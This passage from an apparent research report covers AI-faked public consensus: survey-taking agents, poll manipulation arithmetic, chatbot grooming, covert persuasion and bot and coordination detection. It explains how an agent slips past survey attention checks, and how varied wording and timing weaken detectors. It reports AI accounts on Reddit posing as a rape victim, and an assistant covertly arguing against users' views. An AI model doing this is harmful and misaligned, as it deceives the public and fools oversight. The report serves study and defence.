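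1. The program invents a person, drawing age, race, education, income, state and other traits at random in roughly the proportions found in the US population.
2. It reads each survey page, turning any pictures or videos into text.
3. It gives an LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, the question, the invented person's details and all of that person's earlier answers.
4. It enters the LLM's answer as a human would. It waits for as long as someone with that education might take to read the question, moves the mouse and types letter by letter, with typing errors and corrections.

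The instructions were about 500 words long and didn't tell the agent how to answer any particular question, but its answers were still consistent with each other. For example, when posing as an 88-year-old, it reported having three children but spending no time at their sports matches, because they had grown up.

Westwood gave the agent 20 standard attention checks, questions that catch people who aren't reading, and ran each one 300 times. The agent passed all but 10 of the 6,000 attempts (99.8%). It also never claimed to have visited the moon or been elected president. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for an LLM but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution, the agent declined 97.7% of the time. One weakness was that it named 74.8% of state capitals correctly, too many for an average American.

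Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions was enough to bias its answers. When Westwood told it never to answer negatively about China, the share of its invented people who named China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. Instructions to favour the Republicans raised the Republican share of the presidential vote from 38.3% to 97.3%. The invented people still reported the same party loyalties as before, so a pollster who checked whether the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would not notice the bias.

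### How few false answers it takes

Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 false respondents would have put the other candidate ahead in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which had an average of 1,599 respondents.

In a poll of 1,599 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people, so adding 17 respondents who all back the trailing candidate will reverse it. Before any adjustments that pollsters make afterwards, 52 false respondents are enough to overturn a lead of about three points. Moving the new result outside the poll's margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false respondents.

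These numbers are small because the race was close. A careful reader would already treat a one-point lead as a tie, so reversing it shouldn't change much, though headline writers are often less careful. The trick would work much less well on a question where the public splits 70 to 30, because reversing that result in a poll of the same size would take about 640 false respondents.

Averaging several polls helps only partly. Westwood also considered an operator who adds fewer than 30 false respondents to each sample of 1,500 in five polls out of ten. Thirty would shift the gap between the candidates by about two points in each affected poll, without making any of them look like an outlier. The average of all ten would shift by about one point.

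Westwood calculated this and didn't plant answers in real polls. There seems to be no documented case of anyone using AI agents to swing a political poll.

### What the polling firms replied

Survey companies answered that getting through one questionnaire is much easier than getting into a poll. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) lists what an agent would need to join the firm's panel (the pool of people it surveys repeatedly), including a mobile number from a paid carrier, personal details that match public records, a steady location and consistent answers over months. Verasight also limits how many surveys each person can take, so cheating earns little money.

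*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument more generally. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey when somebody gives it the link. To distort polls regularly, agents would also have to create accounts, build up believable histories and avoid the checks that look for groups of similar respondents. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the agent's code, so others can't test the claims. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

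Westwood had acknowledged that an operator would need accounts and would have to be selected. The disagreement is mainly about how hard that is. Verasight's safeguards are imperfect. Mercer found that some bogus respondents could give a name and address that matched a real voter, possibly someone else's details. Keeping only respondents who matched made Mercer's sample worse, partly because many honest respondents had refused to give their address.

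In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents in seven real survey panels. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person to measure how often humans fail, then counted failures online.

| Where respondents came from | Failed at least one of the five best tests |
|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
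| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's panel from Amazon's MTurk | 41.0% |

A failure doesn't prove that an agent gave the answers, because people who paste text or look up answers can fail too. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article from the Association for Psychological Science, reports a finding by a researcher named Litman that apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English and wanted the money. Each panel in the table supplied only 76 to 205 respondents, but the gap between the best and worst panels is too large to be chance, and a poll's reliability may depend heavily on where the pollster bought its sample.

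The tests caught every fully automated agent except one, whose designer knew exactly what the tests were. That agent took 22.5 minutes per survey and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues infer that such agents are too expensive to be common.

That is a good argument about people who cheat for money, but a political operator doesn't need to make a profit. The 52 false respondents in Westwood's calculation would cost about $324 at $6.23 each. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) gives a cost of five cents each for Westwood's own agent, which would bring the total down to $2.60. Getting 52 accounts into the right poll would be harder than paying for them.

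Pew avoids opt-in samples altogether by mailing letters to randomly chosen home addresses, so nobody can volunteer. A respondent could still use AI to answer, but only under one name. Many pollsters don't use this method because it costs more.

### Flooding the web so that chatbots repeat a claim

People increasingly ask an AI assistant what is happening instead of reading several reports, which gives operators a new target. In early 2025, the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, used the term "LLM grooming" for flooding the web with material so that language models repeat it. The material could reach a model in two ways. A company may include it in the data used to train its next model, which takes months, and the operator can't be sure of the result. Or an assistant may search the web while answering a question and rely on the pages it finds, which can happen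 within hours of publication.

The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project estimated that the network publishes more than three million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, which is one reason to think they are meant for machines to read.

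In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in about a third of their answers, and seven of the ten cited the network's articles.

Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reached a much less alarming conclusion that August in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They questioned four chatbots and found that only 5% of answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites, most of them with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. These references appeared mainly in answers about subjects that reputable outlets had barely covered. They attribute the references to these "data voids", where a search finds little besides such sites, and see little evidence of successful grooming.

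The difference comes partly from the questions. NewsGuard chose stories because the network had pushed them, and some of its prompts were leading or imitated a user who wanted propaganda. Its figure therefore measures how chatbots handle difficult cases and is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. NewsGuard also sells data to AI companies to help them avoid such errors.

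But an operator can also use a data void to manipulate chatbots, by inventing a story that no reputable outlet has covered and publishing 150 copies of it. An assistant that finds five of those copies may tell the user that several outlets report the story. Neither study compared the same chatbots before and after the network published its articles, so neither can show that the number of articles affected their answers.

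When little has been written about a topic, a single page may be enough to shape what AI systems say about it. In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain put a joke ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs on a personal website, with himself in first place. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it. Companies do the same for profit. Axios reports that they publish product rankings that favour their own goods, hoping that chatbots will repeat them to shoppers. If the chatbots do, shoppers get the seller's opinion from a source that seems neutral.

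### When the audience is made of AI agents

AI agents also take cues from one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had agents play a version of the naming game that Centola's human players played. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them to agree as a group, but whole populations settled on one name. Some populations favoured particular names even when agents asked individually had no preference.

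The researchers then added committed agents that always gave a different name. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the population adopted that name. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the LLM, compared with about 25% in the human groups.

In that experiment, any agent could meet any other. Two papers from October 2026 studied agents that could talk only to their neighbours in a network. The papers measured different things, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, found that the shape of the network matters a good deal, while Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, found that it explains almost none of the outcome.

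| | Passaro and colleagues | Dhayalkar |
|---|---|---|
| What agents decide | Which of two words to use | How likely a claim is to be true |
| Reward for agreeing | Yes | No |
| What the study measures | How fast agents agree, and how many committed agents can overturn the result | The population's average belief after 30 rounds |
| Committed agents | As many as it takes, in well-connected or poorly connected positions | At most 10% |
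| LLMs | Four, including GPT-4o | Eight small open models |

Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which a few have many more contacts than the rest. Committed agents typically had to make up 35% of the population if they held the least connected positions, 16% if placed at random and 3% if they held the best connected positions. Sparse networks also slowed agreement, by up to twelve times.

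Dhayalkar measured how each LLM changed its confidence in a claim after receiving another participant's estimate, then used those measurements to simulate 10,000 agents. The population's final average confidence depended on the LLM and on the wording of the messages. For one model, changing only the wording moved that average by as much as 85 points out of 100. With four of the eight models, the population came to accept common myths, such as that people use only 10% of their brains. Groups of 12 actual LLM agents drifted the same way without any committed members, so this can happen without an operator pushing them. Each exchange made the agents slightly more confident, and these small errors accumulated.

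The papers largely agree where they overlap. Passaro and colleagues also found that the network rarely changed which side won. The same word won in 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement. Dhayalkar's committed agents always rated the claim 95% likely to be true, even when it was false. They mostly prevented agreement and moved the average belief by at most 15 points out of 100. But they made up at most 10% of the population, which would often have been too few in the word game too, unless they held the best-connected positions.

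An operator could draw a different lesson from each paper. To get agents to adopt a convention, where matching everyone else matters most, the operator could put a few stubborn agents where many others will meet them. To get agents to believe a false claim, it would be better to choose one the model already tends to accept and experiment with the wording. Both papers used models that are now old and simplified agents that exchanged only words or percentages, so their figures may not hold for agents that buy goods or do research for someone.

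### When AI summarises the public

Officials who receive thousands of comments have good reason to let AI sort them. In May 2025, the British government described a trial of Consult, a tool that groups consultation responses into themes and counts how many responses raise each one. It handled about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, and its results were close to those of human readers.

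A tool like this can count messages correctly but misrepresent how many people hold each view. Suppose 300 residents write to a council about a cycle lane, 200 in favour and 100 against, and one operator adds 400 differently worded objections. A summary would be correct that 500 of the 700 messages, or 71%, oppose the lane. But a summary that describes "most respondents" as opposed would count the operator as 400 people, when two-thirds of the residents who wrote support the lane.

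A summary also removes clues that messages may be fake. Someone reading the South Coast emails could notice that one thanked an official for opposing the official's own rule, but in a summary that email becomes one more objection. Companies run the same risk when they use AI to summarize customers' posts, as do shoppers when they rely on a website's one-sentence summary of hundreds of reviews.

Officials can reduce the risk by asking for a list of the different arguments without totals. The 400 objections to the cycle lane would then be reduced to a few points, and the operator would gain little by repeating them. But elected officials may want to keep the totals.

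There seems to be no documented case of an AI summary misleading an official in this way. If it happened, the error could spread further than the fake messages. Once a council has published a report stating that most respondents opposed the cycle lane, reporters and chatbots can cite it as an official source.

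## How much do such campaigns change what people think and whom they trust?

The best study of a real campaign found no detectable effect on what people believed or how they voted. In experiments, an AI system can change many people's minds if they sit down and talk to it. These findings are compatible, because a false crowd can have four different effects and evidence for one is not evidence for the next:

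1. **Exposure:** people see the posts.
2. **Perceived public opinion:** they come to think that many others hold the view.
3. **Private opinion:** they adopt the view themselves.
4. **Behaviour:** they vote, buy, sign or complain differently.

Suppose a campaign against a new tram line reaches 20,000 of a city's 100,000 voters. Of those, 5,000 conclude that most residents oppose the tram, 500 change their own minds and 100 change their votes. The operator can truthfully claim to have reached a fifth of the electorate, even though the campaign changed the votes of only 0.1% of it. People can also change what they do without changing their minds, as many of Asch's subjects did when they went along with a group they didn't believe.

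### The Russian campaign of 2016

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, followed 1,496 American Twitter users through the 2016 presidential election. They surveyed the users in April and again just before the vote, and asked afterwards how they had voted. They also collected the posts of every account the users followed. Twitter later published a list of the Russian accounts, so the researchers could count how many posts from those accounts had appeared in each user's timeline.

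Perhaps 32 million Americans had at least one such post in their timelines, but 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mostly reached people who already favoured Donald Trump.

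Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's views on eight issues, in how polarised they thought the candidates were, or in their votes. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread). In their model, exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in Trump's vote, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

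That interval leaves room for a small effect. Trump won Wisconsin by only 0.77 points, although Hillary Clinton would have needed several other states too to win the election. The study also provides limited evidence about heavy exposure, which was concentrated among 1% of its 1,496 participants. Most of those 15 people were probably committed Republicans, and heavy exposure might affect undecided voters differently. The data covered only Twitter and didn't show which posts people read, and exposure wasn't assigned at random. Schroeder and colleagues cite the study as finding no effect on turnout, but staying at home was only one part of a broader measure of people abandoning their preferred candidate.

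### Why sceptics expect small effects

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI were overblown. They reasoned that misinformation was already plentiful and easy to produce, and that its influence was limited mainly because few people wanted it. Those people tended to agree with it already, so more or better-written misinformation would change little.

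This argument is strongest for material that people seek out. Faked agreement can also reach someone who only wanted to read the news and glanced at the comments. By election day in 2016, 75–80% of the exposures that Eady and colleagues recorded came through retweets, mostly from ordinary accounts that people followed. Even so, a comment that someone happens to see competes for attention with everything else on the page.

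Reviews of recent elections mostly support the sceptics. After the 2024 US election, PolitiFact concluded that the expected surge of AI misinformation had not arrived. Harvard's Ash Center thought that a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice had made little difference to the New Hampshire primary, and found it unclear whether Russian efforts to use AI had achieved much. Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) also found little clear evidence of an impact, though some experts warned that the full impact wasn't yet known.

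Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups placed 90% of the ads, and the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Two analyses judged that AI had not swayed the vote (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*; CNA, 2026, *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*).

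James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, was a frequent target of deepfakes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that in October, a Russia-linked video falsely accused him of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims. Talarico still won the race.

However, an election result is a crude test. The Republicans might have lost by more without the ads, and Talarico might have won by more without the video. The reviews also focus mainly on ads and deepfakes, which try to persuade voters directly. They contain little evidence about whether invented supporters can make a view look popular.

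### What one AI speaker can do

The case for concern rests largely on experiments in which people talk with LLMs. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 LLMs. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The leading models moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points more than a control condition. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

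The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. A single 200-word message, with no conversation, moved opinions by about 7 points. Such a message is closer to what a fake account posts on a forum, though forum users can scroll past it.

Voters' views of candidates seem harder to change, at least in the United States. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Hause Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot moved likely Trump voters about four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to ten points.

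AI can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports studies in which people were asked to sign real petitions with their own names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An operator could therefore use AI to collect thousands of signatures while changing few minds. This would be mobilisation rather than synthetic consensus, because the signatories would be real.

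In all these experiments, researchers paid people for their attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built assistant. For one group, the assistant spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

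| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitudes | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |

The one-point change is too small to distinguish from zero. The covert assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers had added features to encourage discussion of economics. Repetition didn't seem to help much. People whose habits gave the assistant more opportunities received more than twice as many persuasive messages but were no more persuaded.

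People also rarely ask chatbots about elections. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. This suggests that conversation experiments overstate how much chatbots influence people in daily life. The result is less reassuring about fake accounts, which can start threads without waiting for someone else to raise the topic.

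### The hidden experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. From November 2024 to March 2025, their AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, the researchers used another model to infer the user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts so that the AI could tailor its argument.

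Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones.

Nobody on the forum had consented, and its rules forbade undisclosed AI. In their instructions to a model, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. They told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators complained. The university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

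The setting was realistic, but the data can't support a general estimate of how persuasive AI is. People go to that forum to have their views challenged, and they may award a delta partly out of courtesy. A delta also doesn't show whether the new opinion lasted. The human comments may have been a weak comparison, since an AI account always writes a full reply and a person in a hurry may not. Without a published analysis, other researchers can't easily check how the team handled such differences.

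Like the conversation experiments, this one measured how well individual messages persuade. A test of a false crowd would compare one account making an argument with forty accounts making the same argument. Some laboratory studies of conformity vary the number of voices this way, but with small groups and over a short time.

In *The Disconcerting Potential of Online Disinformation*, Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle (2021) tested something closer to a real campaign. They showed 2,353 people pro-Russian comments like those an astroturfing campaign would post. The comments changed some opinions and made people less certain of their views, even when the researchers had warned them beforehand. But the comments also contained arguments, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from the apparent support.

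### Why the effects are hard to measure

Investigators may mostly catch the weaker campaigns. A crude network repeats itself, attracts few readers and gets banned, while a better one might pass for a local residents' group. But investigators may also be more likely to catch campaigns with large audiences, because more people have a chance to notice something odd. Nobody can tell which bias is stronger without knowing how many campaigns went unnoticed.

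Real campaigns also lack a comparison group. To learn how fake opposition changed a town's view of a tram line, a researcher would need a similar town without it, and would have to stop news from travelling between the two. Comparing exposed and unexposed people in the same town doesn't solve the problem, because the exposed people may have been angrier to begin with, and they may repeat what they read to their neighbours.

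Patrick Warren, Darren Linvill and colleagues partly avoided this problem by measuring conversation instead of opinion. Linvill and Warren describe the work in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). A Russian campaign called Storm-1516 had invented 11 stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife buying luxuries. Many of the stories contained a word rarely used in connection with him, such as "Cartier". The team counted the posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and that word before and after each story appeared. On average, about 8% of the posts about Zelenskyy in the week after a story's release concerned that story.

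That is a large share of a conversation about a world leader, and the earlier weeks are a reasonable baseline. But a count of posts can include those from people mocking or correcting a story, and from the campaign's own influencers. The figure shows that the operators could change the subject, but not that readers believed them.

Small effects also take very large samples to detect. Suppose opinion on the tram line is evenly split and a campaign shifts it by one percentage point. A simple experiment would need about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their final comparison, too few to tell whether their one-point effect was real.

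A one-point change would not change most decisions, but it could matter in a contest as close as Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. However, analysts can usually identify such a contest only after the votes are counted, and almost anything that happened during the campaign could explain so small a difference.

### Misleading a board instead of the public

Manufactured stakeholder pressure can succeed without changing public opinion, because the operator only needs a few decision-makers to misjudge what the public thinks. Two changed votes would have reversed the South Coast board's decision on gas heaters, and the XZ Utils complainants had to convince only one person, Lasse Collin. Linvill makes a similar point about propaganda, which can target "policymakers who believe that this is what people believe".

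Eady and colleagues found no measurable effect of Russian posts on voters' opinions in 2016, but they didn't study whether the posts had misled senators about what voters wanted. Their result is therefore no reason to think that boards are safe from such campaigns.

David Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that American state politicians of both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were. One likely reason was that Republicans contacted politicians more often. The study didn't involve fake messages, but it suggests that officials judge public opinion partly by who contacts them.

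A board can be hard to mislead because its members can call a colleague or commission a poll, and many will have already made up their minds. A manager can check sales figures. But an operator may need to mislead only two or three people to win a committee vote, compared with thousands of voters to win a referendum. Studies of mass persuasion don't measure that risk, and hardly anyone has tested it directly.

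### When people mistake a real public for a fake one

In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake a photograph of a crowd at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people and several news organisations had been there to see the crowd. It would be much harder to prove that an online crowd was made up of real people.

People are also quicker to suspect opponents than allies. In *Disagree? You Must Be a Bot!* (2021), Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that participants tended to rate Twitter profiles as more bot-like when they disagreed with the profiles' views. An official who dislikes a flood of complaints may make the same mistake.

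Activists can also wrongly dismiss real people as fake. When the Sierra Club described all 20,000 South Coast emails as AI-generated, it dismissed at least two people who had confirmed sending theirs, and possibly thousands more. A developer could similarly cite the fake Chinese accounts that OpenAI exposed as a reason to ignore real residents who object to data centres.

Politicians can gain support by falsely dismissing a true scandal as misinformation. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) with more than 15,000 American adults. The tactic worked when people had read about the scandal, but not when they had seen it on video. Genuine online comments are also text, so they might be easy to dismiss in the same way, although the experiments did not test claims that public support was fake.

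The measured effects on trust are modest, and the evidence comes mostly from studies of other kinds of deception. *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick (2020), tested how people in Britain responded to a deepfake of Barack Obama. It left more of them uncertain than deceived, and the uncertainty lowered their trust in news on social media. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users of the covertly persuasive assistant trusted it about as much as other users trusted theirs, but they rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

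After the midterms, experts told CNA that the real harm from AI ads and foreign meddling might be deeper divisions and less trust. Open Measures' *After the Vote* reports that the results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity. Neither assessment separates AI's contribution from the other causes of tension in American politics.

In UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author of the *Science* paper on swarms, warns that if people stop trusting strangers online, this could empower celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to break through. A famous person's audience already knows who is speaking, but forty tenants posting the same complaint from new accounts look much like a bot network.

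Some operators may even want to get caught. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that an exposed campaign can cause as much confusion as a successful one, because people start to doubt genuine users. They don't treat the 2016 Russian operation as a complete failure, since its aims included spreading distrust. Eady and colleagues think the operation's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, and they point to continuing doubts about whether Trump's victory was legitimate. They didn't measure that effect, and Russia's hacking of Democratic emails gave people a separate reason to doubt the result.

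## How can a faked consensus be told from a real one?

A detector of fake support may check whether a machine wrote the text, whether a program runs the account, or whether several accounts are working together. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) similarly distinguishes between detecting content, accounts and campaigns. Only the third check bears directly on whether a thousand messages represent a thousand independent opinions.

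Detecting AI text or automated accounts gives only clues about whether the people behind a set of comments are acting independently. A resident who asks a chatbot to word a complaint is still one resident with one complaint, even if a detector correctly labels the letter as AI-written. Forty people whom a sponsor pays to post in their own words would pass both a text detector and a bot detector, although all forty were following the sponsor's orders. Both checks are still worth running, because anyone faking a large crowd cheaply will probably use AI text and automated accounts.

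### Can anyone recognise AI text?

Most people can't tell the two apart. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 participants correctly judged 50–52% of AI-written self-descriptions, about as well as guessing. In another study it cites, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

People who often use LLMs for writing are much better than others at spotting AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid nine people to judge articles, half of them AI-written. Four who rarely or never used LLMs for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones, and were confident in their answers. Five frequent users caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The five frequent users' majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles. The AI articles came from 2024 models, and the articles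 ran up to 1,000 words, so a council clerk skimming 80-word emails would probably do worse.

AI-text detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source alternative. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages, and its error rates generally stayed below 1% even on short ones, according to The Decoder. The other two commercial tools had trouble with very short texts and with AI text that another program had disguised. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human texts, according to a University of Chicago brief on the study, published under the same title (BFI, 2025). An official who hears that an AI detector flagged some letters therefore needs to ask which detector it was.

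Social media posts are harder to classify because they are short and informal. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had LLMs imitate real users of Reddit and Telegram, then trained detectors to tell the imitations from the originals. They scored each detector by how often it rated an AI message as more suspicious than a human one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The best detector scored 0.97 on posts like those it had trained on, but the best score on posts from unfamiliar AI-run Twitter accounts was about 0.72.

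Averaging the scores of all an account's posts raised the best result on those Twitter accounts to 0.99, and 20 posts per account were enough for about 0.97. This is encouraging for social networks but doesn't help much with a public consultation, where most people write once. The Twitter bots were also fairly easy to detect, since they predated today's best models and researchers had originally found them because they gave themselves away. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detectors to ban accounts automatically.

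### Bots that the detector has never met

Bot detectors examine how an account behaves as well as what it writes. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines profile details, patterns of posting and replying, and signs of AI text. It correctly classified 98.5% of accounts in one collection of LLM-driven bots and people, and 97.5% in another, BotSim-24. Several older detectors correctly classified only half the accounts in BotSim-24.

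In both cases, TRACE-Bot had trained on other accounts from the same collection. On BotSim-24, whose bots came from a simulated network, profile details alone gave 99% accuracy, better than the full system. The bots' profiles may have differed from people's in some obvious way that real operators wouldn't repeat. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* warns that such tests often inflate performance, and recommends comparing bots with people who post equally often.

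La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, tested bot detectors on a campaign the detectors had not encountered before. The data came from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 225 human accounts and 80 bots. A non-LLM program steered the bots and had learned by trial and error to gain influence without getting caught.

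Detectors trained on older collections of bots correctly classified 39–56% of the accounts. One of them labelled every account a bot and was still right 51% of the time, so about half the accounts must have been bots, and random guessing would have done about as well as the software. The participants' combined reports were right 64.5% of the time but missed about half the bots, mainly because nobody had reported those accounts. After researchers retrained the detectors on accounts from the same experiment, the most accurate combination of software and human reports reached 79.5%. In a real campaign, such training examples become available only after someone has exposed part of it.

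In June 2026, *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* reported that there was still no public, manually labelled dataset of confirmed LLM-run accounts, so it is unclear how well any detector would do against a current swarm of them.

### Looking for accounts that are too alike

Coordination detection needs no examples of earlier bots. It starts from the assumption that independent people will differ, and searches for accounts that resemble one another more than they should. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method and applied it to several kinds of behaviour. Their study of 2,945 Twitter accounts that posted pictures about the Hong Kong protests shows how it works:

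1. **Choose a trace.** This is something that independent people are unlikely to share, such as the same links, wording, posting times or sequence of hashtags. Here the trace was the pictures themselves. The researchers left out accounts with fewer than five picture posts, since a couple of matches could easily be chance.
2. **Record which accounts left which traces.** Software listed the pictures that each account had posted and treated slightly cropped or brightened copies as the same picture. In other cases, the researchers gave popular items less weight, because it isn't suspicious for many accounts to repost a famous person.
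3. **Score every pair of accounts.** The score was the number of pictures that both had posted, divided by the number of different pictures that either had posted. Two accounts that had posted ten different pictures between them and had eight in common would score 0.8.
4. **Keep only the strongest links.** The researchers kept the top 1% of scores and discarded the rest.
5. **Find the clusters and inspect them.** Accounts that remained linked, directly or through others, formed a group. The researchers found three suspicious groups with 315 accounts in total, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

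The fourth step is the weakest, because even a crowd with no coordination has a top 1%. Pacheco and colleagues suggest a stricter test: shuffling the records many times and counting how often equally strong links appear by chance. They also recommend reading the accounts' posts, since the method doesn't show whether a group is honest.

Detecting coordination between accounts also doesn't show whether they are automated. When the researchers ran a bot detector on the coordinated accounts in three of their studies, most of the accounts in two of the studies looked human, so a search for bots alone would have missed them.

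### What varied wording and timing hide

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) measured how much LLMs weaken these traces. The researchers took six months of messages from 195 real Telegram channels about the wars involving Israel, Gaza and Iran, and added campaigns by 5 to 20 invented channels to copies of the data. An LLM wrote all the invented channels' posts, including ten ordinary ones a day as cover. None of the invented messages appeared on Telegram. Because the researchers knew which channels were fake, they could check whether each detection was correct.

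The table uses the same scale as before, on which 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect.

| Trace | When the campaign left it | When the campaign varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Perfect | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same moment | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same link | Perfect | No use |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 1.00 if the channels posted often, 0.87–0.94 if they posted seldom |

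Similarity in meaning remained detectable because the invented channels still had to make the same point. The detector matched their messages even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. A campaign could avoid such matches by making different points, but then it would no longer look like many people agreeing on one thing.

Quiet campaigns were much harder to find than a score of 0.87 suggests. When each channel pushed the campaign's message only once a day, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. For the hardest campaign, a threshold low enough to catch eight of its ten channels also flagged about 17% of the real channels, or roughly 32. Only about one in five flagged channels therefore belonged to the campaign.

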